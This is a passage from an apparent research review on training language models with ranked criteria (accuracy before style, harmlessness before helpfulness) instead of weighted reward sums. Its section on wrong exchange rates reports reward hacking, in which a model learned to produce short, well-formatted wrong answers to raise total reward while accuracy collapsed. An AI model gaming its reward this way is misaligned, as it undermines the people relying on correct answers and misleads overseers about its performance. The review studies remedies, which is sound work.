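Other work makes the reward readable without changing the choice rule. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned a tree of yes-or-no tests from people's preferences between recorded behaviours. Each test checks whether a measurement is above a threshold, and each leaf of the tree has its own reward. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) refined the method and found that trees with about 20 leaves were broadly competitive with neural networks on simulated aircraft-handling tasks.

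A tree like this resembles a priority rule because it could give every unsafe answer a low reward at the first test and apply style tests only to the safe ones. It still gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. In the aircraft tasks it also adds up the rewards from every moment of a flight, so enough time in a good state can make up for a short time in a bad one. The main advantage for a developer is that someone can read the tests and notice if style is tested before safety.

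### A preference or a distortion

The table shows the probability that each model assigns to choosing the more accurate answer as the other answer's style lead grows. The more accurate answer leads on accuracy by 1.0, and the other leads on style by the amount shown. The weighted sum and the model with one selected criterion use weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for style. LORI uses the thresholds and consistency from the vaccine example and splits unresolved ties evenly.

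| Style lead | Weighted sum | LORI | Only the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 61% | 89% | 65% |
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 40% |
| 8 | 27% | 88% | 17% |

As the style lead grows, LORI's prediction stays almost level, while the weighted sum's prediction shifts gradually toward style. A model that selects only the largest gap drops accuracy from the comparison as soon as the style lead passes 1.0, which is nearly the opposite of giving accuracy priority. Doubling both gaps is another test, because it can change a threshold rater's choice by lifting the accuracy gap above the threshold but never changes which criterion has the larger gap. Enough comparisons of these kinds could therefore show which model best describes a group of raters.

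They could not show what the developer should do with that description. LORI treats the order it finds as the rater's preference, so a policy trained on its rewards would keep to that order even if it was only a shortcut. Bower and Balzano treat what people overlook as lost information and use the fitted weights to restore it, so their weighted sum would trade criteria off even for a rater who really does rank them.

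Cousins and colleagues face a similar choice because their axioms describe how people would ideally decide. They ask whether a system that follows the model is faithful to the process people use or to an idealised version of it.

A developer needs other evidence of what raters want, such as their judgments of the same pairs with more time, or their rankings of larger sets of answers. But a ranking must put the options in a single order, so it cannot contain a cycle even if the person's preferences do. For the four district pairs on which the two tasks disagreed, people may have overlooked something in the direct comparison, or ranking a larger set may have made them judge differently.

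## Training a policy without losing the priorities

A developer who decides that the raters' priorities are real still has to train a policy that follows them. Training searches for the answers that score highest, so if the reward model uses a wrong exchange rate between criteria, training tends to find the answers whose scores that error raises most.

### How a policy profits from a wrong exchange rate

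Suppose the raters put accuracy strictly first, but the fitted reward prices one unit of accuracy at two units of style, so r = 2 · accuracy + style. A policy that can gain three points of style by giving up one point of accuracy raises its score each time it does so:

- accuracy 8, style 4: r = 2 × 8 + 4 = 20
- accuracy 7, style 7: r = 2 × 7 + 7 = 21
- accuracy 6, style 10: r = 2 × 6 + 10 = 22

The raters would reject both changes. But if the language model starts out equally likely to write any of the three answers, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 writes the last one nearly 500 million times as often as the first.

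How far the policy moves in practice also depends on how easily it can improve each criterion. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. The model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Between training steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because format and length together gained about 0.70.

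The training algorithm can make such a slide hard to reverse. Yuan, Fan and colleagues used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Once nearly every answer in a group is short and wrong, training has few correct answers to reinforce.

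A heavier weight on correctness helps preserve accuracy. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained a larger model for correctness, reasoning quality and brevity. With equal weights, average answer length fell from 16,300 tokens (words or parts of words) to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. With 25 times the weight on correctness, answers averaged 13,300 tokens and accuracy was 70.0%.

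The developers in both experiments chose the weights themselves, so neither experiment involved misinterpreting a rater's comparisons. But a weight has the same effect on training whether a developer chose it or a reward model inferred it from comparisons.

### A single score trained on priority labels

Fitting one score to priority-based choices can still produce a good policy. The best evidence comes from Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*. Their method, HERON, needs no human judgments of pairs. The developer supplies several measured signals, such as queue length and waiting time at traffic lights, and ranks them by importance. HERON then takes these steps:

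1. Run a policy and record the signals for many stretches of its behaviour.
2. Compare two stretches on the top signal. If they differ by more than a threshold, prefer the better one.
3. Otherwise, compare them on the next signal, and so on down the list. Discard the pair if no signal separates them.
4. Fit a reward model to these preferences with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.
5. Train the policy on that reward. If the first policy was poor, repeat the steps with behaviour from the new one.

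Steps 2 and 3 form a threshold priority rule, with each signal's threshold set to its standard deviation in the collected data. If a signal follows a bell curve, two random stretches differ by more than one standard deviation 48% of the time, so the top signal would decide about half the pairs. In the traffic experiment, each level of the list decided a roughly similar share.

Bukharin and colleagues mainly compared HERON with a weighted sum of the same signals, put on a common scale. The weights followed HERON's ranking and decreased geometrically (b, b², b³ and so on), with values of b from 0.1 to 1. At 1, all signals count equally. At 0.1, each signal has ten times the weight of the next, so the sum can come close to a strict priority.

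In the traffic experiment, Bukharin and colleagues simulated four junctions and scored every policy by a weighted sum of six feedback signals, using weights from earlier work. HERON's policy scored higher than policies trained with decreasing weights, and even higher than a policy trained on that weighted sum (p < 0.005).

A weighted sum defined the goal of this test, so no other reward could describe that goal better. HERON's advantage must therefore come from giving the policy a reward that is easier to learn from. Because the test measured a trade-off between signals, a high score is not evidence that the policy put the top signal first. Robot simulations support this reading. The true reward there was also a weighted sum with no clear order among its parts, yet HERON did at least slightly better than the tuned decreasing weights on all four tasks.

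The ranking affected the policy's behaviour. Bukharin and colleagues always ranked the number of cars passing through first, and put queue length, waiting time or delay second. The policy improved on whichever signal they moved up. When waiting time ranked low, performance became unstable, because a policy that neglects it may leave some cars waiting for a long time.

For code generation, the signals were the share of tests a program passed, the type of error and the program's similarity to an expert's solution. On 5,000 Python problems, HERON solved 1.72% with a single attempt, and CodeRL, a method with hand-set rewards, solved 1.71%. With 50 attempts per problem, HERON solved 10.19% and CodeRL 9.81%. After fitting HERON's reward, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied it by a factor that was largest for programs that passed every test, so the results do not come from the Bradley–Terry score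 alone.

The language-model test used answers that annotators had rated on five attributes. Bukharin and colleagues ranked these from most to least important: correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used this ranking to label pairs of answers, then trained a small model, Phi-2, on the pairs with DPO. Four automatic judges preferred its answers to those of the starting model 64.6% of the time on average. For models trained on weighted sums, the figure was 56.1% with equal weights and 57.1% with decreasing weights. But those models were trained with REINFORCE instead of DPO, so the gap may come from the algorithm rather than the labels.

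These experiments show that a single score can be useful without exactly reproducing a priority rule. This may be partly because each new round adds pairs produced by the current policy. A wrong exchange rate does the most harm when the policy reaches answers unlike those in the training pairs. In one run, the reward model's accuracy dropped sharply when the behaviour changed from random to trained, which suggests that the old pairs alone would not have been enough.

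HERON had an easier task than a reward model fitted to human raters, because it applied a known order to measured signals without mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues also did not count how often the trained policies gave up some of the top signal for gains on lower-ranked ones. A policy could make that trade regularly and still win on overall scores.

### Optimising the criteria in turn

Another approach is to keep the criteria separate instead of adding them up. Thresholded lexicographic reinforcement learning sets a target for the first criterion. It trains the policy on that criterion until the policy reaches the target, then trains it on the second while keeping the first at or above the target. If the target for accuracy is 9, a policy that scores 8.5 is trained on accuracy, while a policy that scores 9.2 is trained on style as long as its accuracy stays at 9 or above.

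*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) starts from the idea of fully optimising a language model for harmlessness before starting on helpfulness, but argues that developers have no practical way to do this exactly. The guarantees require well-behaved mathematical functions, which large neural networks are not. Its method, Self-Priority Alignment, instead puts the priority order into the training pairs.

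The method uses a few hundred prompts and no human labels. For each prompt, the model writes three or five answers and scores each from 1 to 10 on helpfulness and on a primary criterion, either harmlessness or honesty. It then writes a refined answer and scores that too. The method drops a prompt if the refined answer doesn't beat all the others on both criteria, or if the scores vary too much or not at all. It then pairs the answers to each remaining prompt and prefers the one with the higher primary score, using helpfulness only to break exact ties. The model trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in total score.

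Huang, Wang and Zhang prove that a weighted sum can give the same labels, because the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. It is enough to give the primary score more than nine times the weight of helpfulness.

That helps to interpret their main comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, with their method and with pairs labelled by weighted sums, using the same loss for both. GPT-4o judged the results on ten-point scales:

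| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Weighted sum, 6 to 4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted sum, 9 to 1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Self-Priority Alignment | 9.90 | 7.14 |

A sum that weights harmlessness 9 to 1 over helpfulness ranks every pair the same way strict priority does, except that it gives a tie when one answer leads by one point on harmlessness and the other leads by the maximum nine points on helpfulness. The priority rule therefore probably doesn't explain the extra point of helpfulness. The refined answers are a more likely source, since they score higher than the others on both criteria and the weighted-sum version does not seem to have used them.

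The gains also carried over only partly to another dataset. When Huang, Wang and Zhang tested the same model on WildGuard, a harder set of safety prompts, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. A strict priority allows that exchange, though the method was meant to improve both. A version with the ordinary DPO loss raised both scores, to 9.57 and 6.25, so the choice of loss seems to matter too.

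### Priorities in each training step

A developer can also enforce the order of priorities in the policy update. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) starts with two separate rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. Adding their advantages can reverse the sign of the primary advantage. If a wrong answer has a primary advantage of −0.5 and an auxiliary advantage of +1.5, the sum is +1, and training makes the wrong answer more likely.

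Their method, PAPO, adds the advantages only when they have the same sign. When the signs differ, it uses

A = A₁ · [1 − tanh(α · |A₂| / |A₁|)]

where A₁ is the primary advantage, A₂ the auxiliary one and α the strength of the auxiliary signal. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the bracket always stays above zero. A conflicting auxiliary signal can shrink the primary advantage but cannot change its sign. With α = 1, the wrong answer in the example gets about −0.002.

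PAPO then recentres the results so that each group averages zero, and this step can change signs again. Take a group of four answers with α = 1:

| Answer | Sum of advantages, rescaled | PAPO before recentring | PAPO after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but too long | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.51 |
| Wrong but short enough | 1.00 | −0.003 | 0.29 |
| Wrong and too long (two answers) | −1.00 | −1.15 | −0.90 |

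The sum gives the correct answer and the short wrong one the same reward. PAPO puts the correct answer well ahead, but it still raises the probability of the short wrong answer. Yuan, Diao and colleagues acknowledge that signs can change at this point, but they prove that an answer favoured by the primary reward always stays above one it disfavours.

That proof does not cover groups in which every answer is wrong. In those groups, all the primary advantages are zero, so the update depends only on brevity. A strict priority rule would also rank the shorter of two equally wrong answers higher, but on hard problems, rewarding brevity may discourage the long reasoning that a correct answer needs.

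Yuan, Diao and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B and tested it on six sets of maths problems. GRPO with added rewards lowered average accuracy from 53.4% to 51.0% and raised the share of answers within the length limit from 56.7% to 81.2%. PAPO raised accuracy to 59.9% and the share within the limit to 87.6%. AIME 2024, a small set of competition problems, accounts for almost four of PAPO's nine points of extra accuracy over GRPO.

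On tasks where the model could call outside tools, PAPO raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.9% with the same number of calls. A version built on PPO, an older training algorithm, gained a similar amount but made about 50% more calls (0.56 per question instead of 0.37). A priority rule permits this second result, in which accuracy, the primary criterion, improved partly because the model did worse on the auxiliary criterion of limiting calls.

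### Choosing a teacher by the first failure

Jang, Campos and Qi apply the order to models instead of rewards. They first train several specialists, each on its own reward, and then use them to teach one student model:

1. The student writes several answers to a problem.
2. The method checks each answer against the criteria in order. On a criterion with a known maximum, such as correctness, an answer fails if it scores below the maximum. On a continuous criterion, it fails if it scores below the group's average.
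3. The specialist for the first failed criterion becomes the teacher for that answer, and the student shifts its word probabilities towards the teacher's. If the answer passes every check, the student stays as it is.
4. Before the shift, the method removes any part of the teacher's correction that opposes a specialist higher in the order.

The last step, applied to every token, is like removing one component of a vector. If the correctness specialist pulls in the direction (2, 0) and the brevity specialist in the direction (−1, 3), the method removes the −1, so the brevity specialist's direction becomes (0, 3).

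In experiments with a model of about 30 billion parameters and three sets of competition problems, Jang, Campos and Qi measured how much of each specialist's improvement the student kept. With four specialists and five criteria, the student kept 90.6% of the accuracy gain and 88.6% of the gain in correct reasoning. The best competing method on accuracy, which counted the other rewards only when the answer was correct, kept 57.1% of the accuracy gain. The difference is only about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, because the best specialist had improved accuracy only from 71.1% to 75.2%.

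The lower-ranked criteria did worse. Scores for verifying the work and for efficient reasoning ended slightly below those of the untrained model, while brevity kept 28% of its gain. Later teachers can end up with too few answers because they only receive those that passed every earlier check. If 70% of answers are correct and each of three further checks passes half of the answers it receives, only about 9% reach the fifth teacher.

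With two specialist teachers, the student matched the stronger one on accuracy and reasoning and kept 46.9% of the brevity gain. But the stronger teacher already had 39.2% of that gain, so the second teacher added little.

Both parts of the method seem to matter when there are four specialists. Assigning teachers at random left accuracy below its starting level. Choosing teachers by the first failure kept 54.0% of the accuracy gain, and removing opposing corrections raised that to 90.6%. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so differences between runs could account for part of the gap.

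### Weights that follow the weakest reward

Yuan, Fan and colleagues, who documented the slide into short wrong answers, propose a remedy that doesn't rank the rewards. Their method, AMRP, keeps a weighted sum but changes the weights during training. Each reward's weight is proportional to the product of three factors. The first grows when the reward is below the average of all the rewards, the second when it fluctuates and the third when it has stopped improving.

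On maths problems with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AMRP reached an average accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for fixed equal weights. Two earlier methods for adjusting weights reached 43.5% and 51.2%. AMRP's average format score was 70.2 out of 100, well below the 94.4 for fixed weights. The accuracy gap between AMRP and fixed weights was much smaller when the training algorithm was PPO, at 57.8% against 54.3%.

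AMRP protected accuracy in these experiments because accuracy was the lagging reward. If accuracy and length had both stood at 0.9 and format at 0.3, the first factor alone would have given format almost seven times the weight of accuracy at the default settings. A developer can add a standing preference for accuracy, but in the reported test this gave 60.2%, no better than the 60.7% without it.

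The studies of PAPO, the ordered teachers and AMRP all compared their method with rewards combined by fixed weights. In the maths experiments below, fixed weights left the model less accurate than before training:

| Method | Accuracy before training | With rewards added up | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO, with GRPO | 53.4% | 51.0% | 59.9% |
| Four ordered teachers | 71.1% | 55.9% | 74.8% |
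| AMRP, with GRPO | 55.9% | 37.5% | 60.7% |

The rows use different models and problems, and the second and third show equal weights, so the methods cannot be ranked from this table. Fixed weights did not lower accuracy in every case. In the AMRP study, they raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5% to 15.9%. All three experiments in the table rewarded both correctness and brevity, and two of them included other rewards. A model can easily shorten its answers, but on hard problems this removes the reasoning that makes them correct. Accuracy and style may conflict less than accuracy and brevity do.

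### Where the order comes from

Most of these methods start from separate measurements or scores and an order the developer has already chosen, and none infers a priority from raters' choices. Unlike them, LORI learns an order from choices. In the cancer simulation, its policies did better on average than those trained on a single reward, though the error bars were wide.

A developer with human raters could ask them for a verdict on each criterion, fit a reward to each set of verdicts, and pass the rewards to a method such as PAPO. The exchange rate between criteria inferred from the raters' overall choices would then no longer matter. But the developer would still need evidence for the order of the criteria, and errors in the first reward would become more serious. For example, if an accuracy model wrongly favours confident answers, other criteria can outweigh that error in a weighted sum,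 but not when accuracy has strict priority over them.

### When trivial gains override everything

A common objection to strict priority is that a trivial gain on the top criterion beats any gain on the lower ones. An answer that scores 8.01 for accuracy beats one that scores 8.00, even if the first is unreadable. If the top criterion is continuous, exact ties almost never happen, so the lower criteria have almost no influence.

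Self-Priority Alignment ranks harmlessness above helpfulness, so noise in the harmlessness scores can decide which answer the policy is trained to produce. Suppose one answer scores one point higher on harmlessness and another scores five points higher on helpfulness. The method ranks the first answer higher, although a one-point difference may be just noise when a small model scores its own work. The method requires a minimum difference between answers, but it adds the gaps on both criteria, so this pair passes with a total of six. The pair also gets a large training weight because the answers' total scores differ by four. A pair with a two-point gain in harmlessness and a two-point loss in helpfulness gets no weight because the total scores are equal.

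The usual response is to ignore differences below a threshold, as HERON does. The threshold should at least exceed the error in measuring the criterion. Beyond that, choosing its size means judging how much accuracy is worth giving up, which brings back a limited form of the trade-off that strict priority was supposed to avoid.

A threshold of one standard deviation depends on how much the collected answers vary. If they range from excellent to terrible, a serious error may fall below the threshold. If they are all nearly equal, the threshold may be so small that trivial differences again decide the comparison. Bukharin and colleagues found that thresholds from zero to two standard deviations worked well, but they measured overall performance, not losses on the top signal.

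Thresholds on the gap between two answers can also create preference cycles, and repeated training may then slowly erode a higher-priority criterion. Suppose the threshold for accuracy is 0.5 and each round of training improves style but lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, from 8.0 to 7.6, then 7.2, then 6.8. Each round counts as a tie on accuracy, but in a direct comparison the first policy would beat the last because the total loss of 1.2 points exceeds the threshold. HERON compares behaviour from the same round, so its later rounds could miss such a decline. Adding answers from the original policy to every round would reveal it, but those comparisons can complete a cycle that no single score can fit.

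Setting a target for accuracy, as in thresholded lexicographic reinforcement learning, avoids both the cycles and the slow decline. If the target is 9, every answer at or above 9 counts as accurate enough, whatever the other answer's score, and no series of small steps can take the policy below 9 undetected. However, training does not reward accuracy gains beyond 9. Below 9, an answer at 8.9 still beats one at 8.8 regardless of style, so the objection from trivial gains still applies to any policy that has not reached the target.
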